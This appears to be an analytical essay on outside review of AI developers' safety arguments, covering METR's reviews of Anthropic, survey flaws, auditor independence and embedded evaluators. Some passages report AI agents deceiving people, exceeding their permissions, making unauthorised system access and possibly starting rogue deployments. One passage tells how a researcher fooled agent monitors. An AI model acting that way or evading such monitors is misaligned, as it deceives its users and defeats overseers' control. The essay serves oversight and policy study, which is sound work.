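Through its access, METR again learned of problems that the public could not have seen. Anthropic told it privately that one of the company's experiments on hidden sabotage had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably worse at such sabotage than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments might have flaws nobody had noticed.

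METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

A lack of known incidents is only as reassuring as the search for them was thorough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. The model had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. It found the cases that search had missed, including this one, in August, while collecting material to give to METR.

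The incident does not show that METR's March verdict was wrong, because the model may have believed its target was simulated. But in October 2025 METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and recording incidents, so that its claims to have found none would be more convincing. Preparing for an outside reader was enough to uncover this incident.

### The survey of sixteen employees

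Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's first under version 3 of its scaling policy, rated the risk from automated research as "very low" because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate such work. The model had scored too well on most of the relevant tests for them to rule out full automation, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to Anthropic, none of the 16 thought it could.

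METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic arrived at that figure. At first, three employees answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR called this a significant issue in its review of the original report. It also published a second review that assumed Anthropic would correct the count.

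The miscount changed only one answer in sixteen. The lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was a bigger problem. Fifteen people who put the chance at 40 per cent would have chosen the same answer as fifteen who put it at 1 per cent, but only the second group's view would support concluding that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people write in any number.

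Anthropic followed up only with the five of 16 respondents who gave worrying answers, which could also have biased the result. If a fifth of each group had misread the question, that would be about one of those five and two of the eleven who gave reassuring answers. Anthropic could have corrected the first person's mistake but would not have learned of the other two. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

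The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Employees read in the introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also knew from its own experiments with software developers that people often misjudge how much AI affects their work.

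Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could do all the engineering and run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of the research. That could greatly speed up AI development and create many of the same dangers as full automation. Anthropic had also assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an argument for it.

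METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

### Why it matters if the evidence was inadequate

Some of the evidence that persuaded METR came from months of public use after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. A company doesn't have this kind of evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

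A weak method can also keep producing reassuring results after they have stopped being true. Suppose a survey like Anthropic's has a 90 per cent chance of finding no concerns if a model cannot automate research, and a 60 per cent chance if it can, giving a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If other evidence already makes it 95 per cent likely that the model lacks the ability, a reassuring survey raises this to about 97 per cent. The company reaches the right conclusion, but the survey has added almost nothing. If a later model has a 50 per cent chance of having the ability, the same survey result lowers that chance only to 40 per cent.

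The company might not notice the difference, because each correct conclusion makes the method look reliable. The Nimrod's owners had a similar experience during the 30 years before the fire. Public use is a better test in METR's case, since many customers try to get as much research out of a model as they can and would probably say so if they succeeded. It is a poorer test of whether a model has hidden goals.

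By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had moved much closer to its threshold for automated research, which a doubling of AI progress can trigger. In its public August report, the company said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in the private version that the true figure might plausibly be above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

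In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate in the autumn was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, an estimate of 1.97 is very weak evidence of whether the true figure is above or below 2.

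METR had unusually good access for this work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't see it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that says it is worried about the speed of AI progress. But outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

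### Four companies at once

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing a developer's argument, so it chose the question and much of the evidence itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including full chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI within their companies.

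METR examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

To assess the means, METR used six sets of standard tests, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own computer systems (*Progress Report March*, 2026). The agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if checking their progress took little effort. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. Their weakness at stealth gives some independent support to Google DeepMind's conclusion that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked exceptional stealth, but it does not fix the flaws in the company's argument.

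METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

To test whether models have the opportunity to evade oversight, one METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic and tried to get past the software that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had had the access they have to a model's chain of thought. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors. That conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their plans, which is why METR had asked Anthropic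 so many questions about training pressure.

METR judged that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February and March 2026. It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

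The four companies had considerable control over what went into the report, though they could not veto it. Each could redact or anonymise its own information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the project without anyone announcing that it had taken part. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

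The right to leave silently creates the same problem as private entries on a leaderboard. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole. This matters even if no company has left silently, because readers cannot tell whether any has.

### Which companies, which documents and which reviewers

The reviewed companies had either invited the reviews or published unusually clear arguments. xAI, which released a model that exceeded the company's own honesty limit, does not appear in any of them. So although the reviews found many faults, they probably give too favourable a picture of the industry's safety arguments.

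Anthropic could also have prevented METR from publishing its reviews in March and May. A favourable review is weaker evidence if the developer could have suppressed an unfavourable one. But Anthropic let METR publish its finding that the company's evidence was inadequate, and nothing important was redacted from either review. Anthropic kept the same veto over a lighter review in October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on the company's internal report. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

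METR could be too lenient because it depends on good relations with the companies it assesses, and it discloses that they have given it access to models and free use of them. Barrett and colleagues came partly from safety engineering, had little contact with Google DeepMind and were deliberately looking for faults, which could make them too harsh. Some of their criticisms were the same as METR's, which makes those criticisms more convincing. Both thought the developers had relied too heavily on tests that a model might recognise or deliberately fail, and both wanted more precise claims about what the models could not do.

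The choice of what to review may matter most. Anthropic's February report covered four kinds of catastrophic risk, and METR reviewed the sections on sabotage and automated research but not the two on chemical and biological weapons. The main safeguards in the two unreviewed sections included filters that block dangerous requests as people make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. A reviewer who only read the February report might also have missed it, but one who could question the staff might have asked which conversations the filters covered.

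## Is there a good case for letting developers judge their own safety arguments for now?

There is a serious argument for letting AI developers decide, for the next few years, whether their own safety arguments are good enough. Outside reviewers have found flaws in these arguments, but that does not settle who should make the decision. A reviewer can find a flaw without knowing how much evidence would be sufficient, and meanwhile the company wants to release its model.

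1. Developers know their own systems best.
2. Methods for testing AI change faster than governments can write rules.
3. No accepted standard exists for an outsider to apply.
4. Early rules could lock in bad tests.
5. Publication, scrutiny by employees and legal liability keep developers honest.
6. Therefore, developers should judge their own safety arguments for now.

Few people defend the whole argument. Dean Ball, Anthropic and supporters of SB 53 have each defended some of its premises, often while arguing for a different conclusion. Most of the premises support a weaker claim at least as well: like British oil companies today, developers should write their own safety cases and choose the evidence, while somebody else decides whether to accept them.

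### Who knows the system best?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues in detail against a central government regulator for AI. He says that regulators of complex technology know much less than the firms they oversee and find it hard not to defer to them. Official approval may then be little more than the company's own verdict.

Ball wrote this while he held fellowships at three policy organisations. He has also been a senior adviser on AI at the White House, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). In *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he announced that he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a team on frontier AI policy. He also predicted there that AI companies would shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about governing frontier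 AI. He may well be right, but his prediction doesn't justify giving companies that role.

Developers know the most about their systems, so it makes sense for them to write the safety cases, but that knowledge is a poor reason to let them judge those cases. The German banks knew more about their borrowers than any supervisor did, but they still underestimated risk where a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold.

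Developers also lack some of the relevant knowledge. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal law clause by clause. In the proposal, OpenAI acknowledges that no private company can match the government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. A developer may know exactly what its model can explain about a virus without knowing whether any terrorist group has the laboratory needed to use that information.

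The government has gaps too. Khan points out that it lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' skilled staff, and that its agencies have no workable arrangements for using secret intelligence in AI evaluations. A good judge would therefore need a lot of help from the developer, which the developer can give without making the decision.

### Rules that go out of date

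Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods become outdated within months. It proposes that developers publish their safety frameworks, certify their own compliance and face legal action if they lie about it.

Ball gives an example of a rule that became outdated. Several laws and bills identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Companies then found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning could make models much more capable, and many of the thresholds would not have covered the improved models. Ball also put the yearly improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms at about 400 per cent. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ in two years (10²⁶/5²), which is below both California's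 threshold and the EU's.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* defends SB 53 on similar grounds. Ball called the bill a "victory for reasonable voices" before the governor signed it, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

These are strong objections to a prescriptive rule that names the tests. The medicine containers that adults could not open show how long a bad test can stay in use. But the objections are weak against a judge who considers whatever evidence the developer brings, as Britain's nuclear inspectors do. Such a judge can ask about a new danger as soon as someone discovers it, without waiting for a legislature to amend a law.

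Speed also gives some support to self-judgement, because outside review takes time. METR's reviews of Anthropic took between four and ten weeks, which is a long wait if a company releases a new model every couple of months. OpenAI's federal proposal would require a government body to test frontier models before release, but a company could release its model anyway if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. Khan notes that the testers could not block a release even if they finished on time, and that an understaffed agency would rarely delay one.

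Ball doubts that Congress would pay for enough staff. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has been short of money and modern computers, even though both parties support its work. But he concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable people despite government pay scales. Khan adds that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

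Another of Ball's objections applies to the judge as well as the rules. He worries that lawyers, doctors, schools and media companies would all lobby a powerful AI agency to hold back products that compete with them. The agency might then reject a sound safety case. Limiting the agency's discretion could reduce this danger. Anthropic (2026) has since suggested, as one option, an agency that could act only on specific violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. For example, it could act if an independent evaluator had too little access or found a significant risk of catastrophe.

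Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on an OpenAI blog that gives his own views, Ball (2026) still accepts that a few serious risks require collective action, which he wants to keep as narrow and modest as possible. His arguments are therefore a case against a single government judge, and he does not use them to defend letting developers judge their own safety cases.

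### Judging without a standard

When Buhl and colleagues wrote about AI safety cases in 2024, they found little clarity about what such a case would look like. The problem remained in February 2026, when Anthropic said that the science of evaluation could not yet provide "dispositive answers" about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high either. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

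Neither an outside judge nor the developer has a firm standard to measure this evidence against. If nobody can say which result would show that a model is safe, a company's verdict that it is safe involves as much guesswork as a regulator's would, and the company has a commercial reason to reach that verdict.

Without a standard, it matters more who decides doubtful cases. Wrongly refusing a safe model delays something useful, perhaps by months, while wrongly accepting a dangerous one may allow irreversible harm. This is a reason to give doubtful cases to someone who does not profit from the release. However, a judge with no standard could also be arbitrary, or could give in to pressure and approve everything, as Westover fears.

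It is also unclear how long "for now" would last. In 2025 Anthropic expected agreed standards to take "months to years", and Khan expects the work to take several years. Waiting for a standard before appointing a judge may delay the standard, because standards often develop through judging. For example, British courts and regulators worked out what "reasonably practicable" means one case at a time.

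Anthropic no longer thinks that transparency is enough. In policy proposals published in June 2026, less than a year after it had argued for self-certification, it wrote that "self-assessment is not enough". It acknowledged that there is not yet a mature industry of independent evaluators, but would require developers to engage at least one evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, but until one passes, Anthropic's own executives continue to judge its risk reports.

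### What keeps a developer honest?

The first four premises explain why it is hard for outsiders to judge these safety arguments. Only the fifth, about publication, staff and liability, gives a direct reason to think a developer's own judgement would be good enough.

There is some evidence for letting developers judge their own safety arguments for now. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked full-time on Anthropic's scaling policy since January 2025, says that publishing a report on the company's safeguards changed how staff behaved. When someone proposed weakening a filter or exempting a customer from it, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This gave staff a reason to avoid risky changes without forbidding any particular one.

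But publication restrains a company only if outsiders can see enough to disagree. Under OpenAI's federal proposal, the developer would write the framework and the report and decide what to remove from them. Khan thinks the permitted reasons for removing information, such as trade secrets and security, are broad enough to cover almost anything. An auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, but not whether the report was complete. Even evaluators who have seen the secret material cannot publish it freely. *Total research transparency would be nice* criticizes the fact that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish.

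In its June proposals, Anthropic said that a reader of a public risk report should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone who had seen everything. Its August report apparently fell short of this, since Anthropic reportedly admitted only in the private version that AI might already be doubling the speed of its research.

Employees see more than the public does, but they depend on the company for their jobs, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made some of them more cautious. A ban on false statements helps against deliberate lies but much less against sincere optimism.

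Liability does not depend on anyone's candour, but it works poorly for the largest harms. Suppose a pause would cost a company $1 billion and prevent a catastrophe costing the world $1 trillion. The pause is worthwhile for the world if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so for a company worth $100 billion, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 100. If the chance is between those two figures, an honest and well-informed company that considered only its own losses would not pause.

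The law on liability for AI is also unsettled. OpenAI's proposal supports liability for severe harms, but only as a general principle, and Khan says legislators would have to turn it into a workable standard. Ball would protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. That may be a fair exchange for accepting an outside certifier, but the threat of lawsuits would be more necessary if developers judged their own safety cases.

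### The pressure to find a model harmless

Karnofsky has also described how self-judgement worked under Anthropic's earlier policy. If the company had concluded that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, it would have had to pause or introduce safeguards that he thought no company could build in time. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky believed that a pause would badly damage the company and do the public little good, because competitors would carry on. He therefore felt pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, and similar pressure when judging the progress of safeguards, though he does not think it led to any unreasonable decisions.

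Karnofsky may be right. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions in the reports it reviewed, even where it found the evidence inadequate. But Karnofsky works for Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy, and people under pressure don't always notice how it affects them.

A company could also reach a badly biased conclusion without making any unreasonable decisions. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and reasonable estimates of each one's probability, given the earlier ones, range from 20 to 40 per cent. Always choosing the lowest estimate puts the overall risk at 0.16 per cent (0.2⁴), while always choosing the highest puts it at 2.56 per cent (0.4⁴), 16 times as much. A reviewer who checked the four estimates one at a time would find them all reasonable in either case.

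Anthropic dealt with the pressure by changing its policy so that a finding of high risk no longer automatically forces the company to pause. Karnofsky thinks this makes it easier to write honest reports. The evidence from German banks supports him on this point, since they did not underestimate risk where their estimates had no effect on capital. But a report that cannot stop a release also provides less protection.

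The alternative is to keep the consequence and give the decision to someone who would not suffer from it. Karnofsky is sympathetic to this in principle and agrees that governments cannot leave the problem to the companies. With enough political will, he would recommend a system inspired by drug regulation, in which developers have flexibility in how they argue that risks are low. He worries that an unreasonable outside reviewer could do a lot of damage, because the company could not easily answer in public without revealing secrets. Even so, he thinks Anthropic should ideally have made external review compulsory at a somewhat lower level of capability.

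### Could any developer make a strong enough case?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce "high-assurance" safety cases if very powerful AI arrived soon. Such a case would show that a company had less than about a 0.25 per cent chance, over its whole existence, of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He gave companies less than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding if, within four years, they built AI that could outdo top human experts at nearly all remote work.

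A company would have to show that even the most capable states could not steal its models, which Greenblatt thought would take too long or cripple the company's other work. It would also have to rule out scheming. Even with unusually favourable evidence, he expected to put the chance of scheming at about 3 per cent. Lowering that to 0.25 per cent would take further evidence that favoured safety by more than 12 to 1. Earlier AI systems could speed up the research, but the company would first have to show that those systems were not sabotaging it.

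Greenblatt did not expect any company to stop because it could not make such a case. A pause might have to last many years, and the company would fall hopelessly behind. He did not think the more responsible companies should necessarily stop either, because they could use their own powerful models to reduce the danger from everyone else's.

Some of the conditions Greenblatt assumed have changed. He saw little prospect of strong government action, but the European Commission can now order a company to withdraw a model, and Anthropic wants governments to be able to block or deter dangerous releases. No government yet requires a high-assurance safety case, though. OpenAI voluntarily delayed training after the Hugging Face break-in. The delay lasted weeks, which fits his expectation that companies would accept short delays but not long ones.

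Other premises now look stronger. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic would pause if it could not show that its models were safe, and in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic also cited RAND's assessment that the highest level of security was "currently not possible". If AI progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated in the autumn, companies may have less time to solve these problems than Greenblatt assumed.

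If Greenblatt is right, any honest judge, inside or outside the developer, would have to reject every safety case for such a system. A developer that judges its own case can quietly lower its standard instead, while a regulator would have to choose openly between stopping the system and accepting more risk.

### A frank report instead of a passing grade

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt proposes that companies concentrate on publishing the evidence for and against danger rather than on safety cases. This evidence would include security incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and the risks the companies cannot rule out. The report would not have to include a verdict on the overall level of risk. He thinks researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will reason less well, especially if everyone knows the company will release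 it anyway. This is close to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias.

Greenblatt also considers the main objection to his proposal, that it might shift the burden of proof. If evidence is scarce and companies can avoid looking for more, readers of a report may think that nobody has shown any danger. A failed safety case would at least show that the company could not demonstrate safety. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, and he wants them to say when they can no longer make a convincing case. But he expects that demanding safety cases would produce bad ones, and he doubts that pointing out their flaws would be enough to make anyone act. One reader replied that changing the document's name would hardly make its writers more willing to discuss extreme dangers.

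In an informal survey, which combined emailed answers with published statements, researchers disagreed about whether AI governance should make safety cases a priority. Joshua Clymer said working on them had improved his thinking about AI risks, but he preferred risk reports for the near term because safety cases take more work and are harder to win political support for. An anonymous expert thought safety cases probably should be a priority, since developers want to release systems that may be unsafe and should have to explain why those systems are safe enough. Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's, thought researchers spent too much time on plans that would need more political will than exists. The survey quoted too few people to show what most experts think. Those quoted disagreed largely about what companies and governments would accept, and none argued that developers should have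 the final say.

Even with a frank report, someone still has to decide whether to release the model. Greenblatt wants outsiders without a financial conflict to review the evidence and the redactions, and ideally to write the report themselves, with the same access as employees. He doesn't think it's obvious that they would do much better than the staff of companies with strong safety teams. But people outside a company can more easily criticise it for excluding a particular reviewer than for whom it puts on an internal team, whose members it may never name.

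## Would reviewers chosen by the company be independent enough?

A company can influence a review by choosing a reviewer who is likely to agree with it, even if it never pressures that reviewer. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure air and water pollution and then sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for filing false reports.

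These rules did not keep the audits honest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to a random half of 473 factories for two years, while the other factories went on hiring their own. A central fund at first paid the assigned auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fund paid for accuracy, and the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per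 audit while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories that had hired their own auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, those auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

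The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories improved most.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at factories that had not hired it, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

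Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They think the changes depended on each other, because a factory could have bribed its assigned auditor if nobody had repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business if factories had chosen them. Some false reporting continued even with all the changes in place. Assigned auditors reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' measurements.

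### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators also have a reason to please the company that selects them, because they want to be invited back. Selection would matter even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw in a safety case. A reviewer assigned at random would miss it 20 per cent of the time. If the company can ask all five for their views first, there is a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that it can appoint one who missed the flaw.

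The repeat measurements are harder to copy for AI safety cases. Gujarat had a legal limit in milligrams, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney ten days later. Two competent people can disagree about the same safety case, and no measurement can settle who is right. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A supervisor of AI evaluators could give them a model with a deliberately hidden fault. The supervisor would not need to know whether evaluators who seldom found such faults were careless or lenient.

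Gujarat's factories also had more to fear from an honest report. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

Gujarat's auditors were mostly commercial firms doing cheap, routine work that nobody else read closely. METR is a non-profit whose influence depends on its reputation, and it has publicly called some of Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The Gujarat experiment is still a good reason not to rely on reputation alone, though it would be unfair to assume that AI evaluators are inventing results as those auditors did.

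### Six parts of independence

A reviewer's independence depends on at least six things: who selects the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer can see, who sets the questions, who controls publication, and what happens after a bad finding. A reviewer can be independent in some of these ways but not others.

For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces agreements with four organisations whose staff will work inside the company as reviewers: METR; Apollo Research, which studies scheming; Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models; and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

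| | Ordinary audit in Gujarat | Reformed audit in Gujarat | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the reviewer | The factory | Researchers, at random | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Pays | The factory | A central fund | Nobody, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Access | Visits arranged in advance | The same, plus unannounced repeat visits | A few models and selected records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
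| Sets the questions | The state | The state | OpenAI and Transluce, by agreement |
| Controls publication | The auditor reports directly to the regulator | The same | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on some results |
| After a bad finding | The regulator can fine or close the factory | The same, with more believable reports | OpenAI decides; a board committee sees the full report |

In ordinary Gujarat audits, the state set the questions and received the reports directly, but the auditors were still not independent enough because the factories selected and paid them. Transluce, by contrast, takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI has a say in the choice of reviewer, the questions and the reporting.

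### Selection and payment

Anthropic's executives have less control over who reviews the company than a Gujarat factory had over who audited it, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their choice. But the trust is still part of the company's governance.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announces that a team from METR has started to receive access similar to an employee's. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

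It is harder to tell whether Accenture meets that standard. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and the money could matter a great deal to Faculty. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not welcome a finding that puts customers off. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

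Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks less like outside review. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do excellent work, but it might receive such an offer again, which gives it an unusual reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

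An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company for access. If OpenAI does not invite Transluce back, Transluce can no longer study OpenAI's unreleased models. The two intend to carry out a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it negotiates the second assessment. Transluce may well ignore this pressure, but a central body that guaranteed access would remove it.

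### Access and questions

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A dangerous model might do serious damage inside the company before anyone outside can test it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone doesn't reveal these.

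Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the November agreements provide less. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes some of the limits on assessors at OpenAI. They cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could matter a lot, because an employee with bad news may not want the company to know they are sharing it. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI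 dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

A reviewer with good access can still answer the wrong question. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments mainly as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for the company's claims. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted assessors to "challenge our assumptions" and find risks it had missed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the company's new principles cover four areas. The first is the safety cases themselves, including whether staff followed the conditions in them and whether training rewards deception. Another is whether safeguards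 withstand attempts to get around them.

The November agreements give assessors some freedom within those areas. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. These questions are useful because the answers could embarrass OpenAI. But OpenAI has the most influence over which parts of its work outsiders examine. A company could receive honest, favourable reviews by inviting scrutiny only of its strongest work.

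### Publication and bad findings

METR (2026) disclosed in June that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. The veto Anthropic kept over several of METR's earlier reviews raises the same doubt about independence.

The newer terms protect reviewers' independence better. Apollo Research plans two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions from its work at Anthropic without a company veto, although Anthropic can still require it to remove some sensitive material.

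Two of the restrictions at OpenAI could hide important findings. Under one, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a team switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo Research finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

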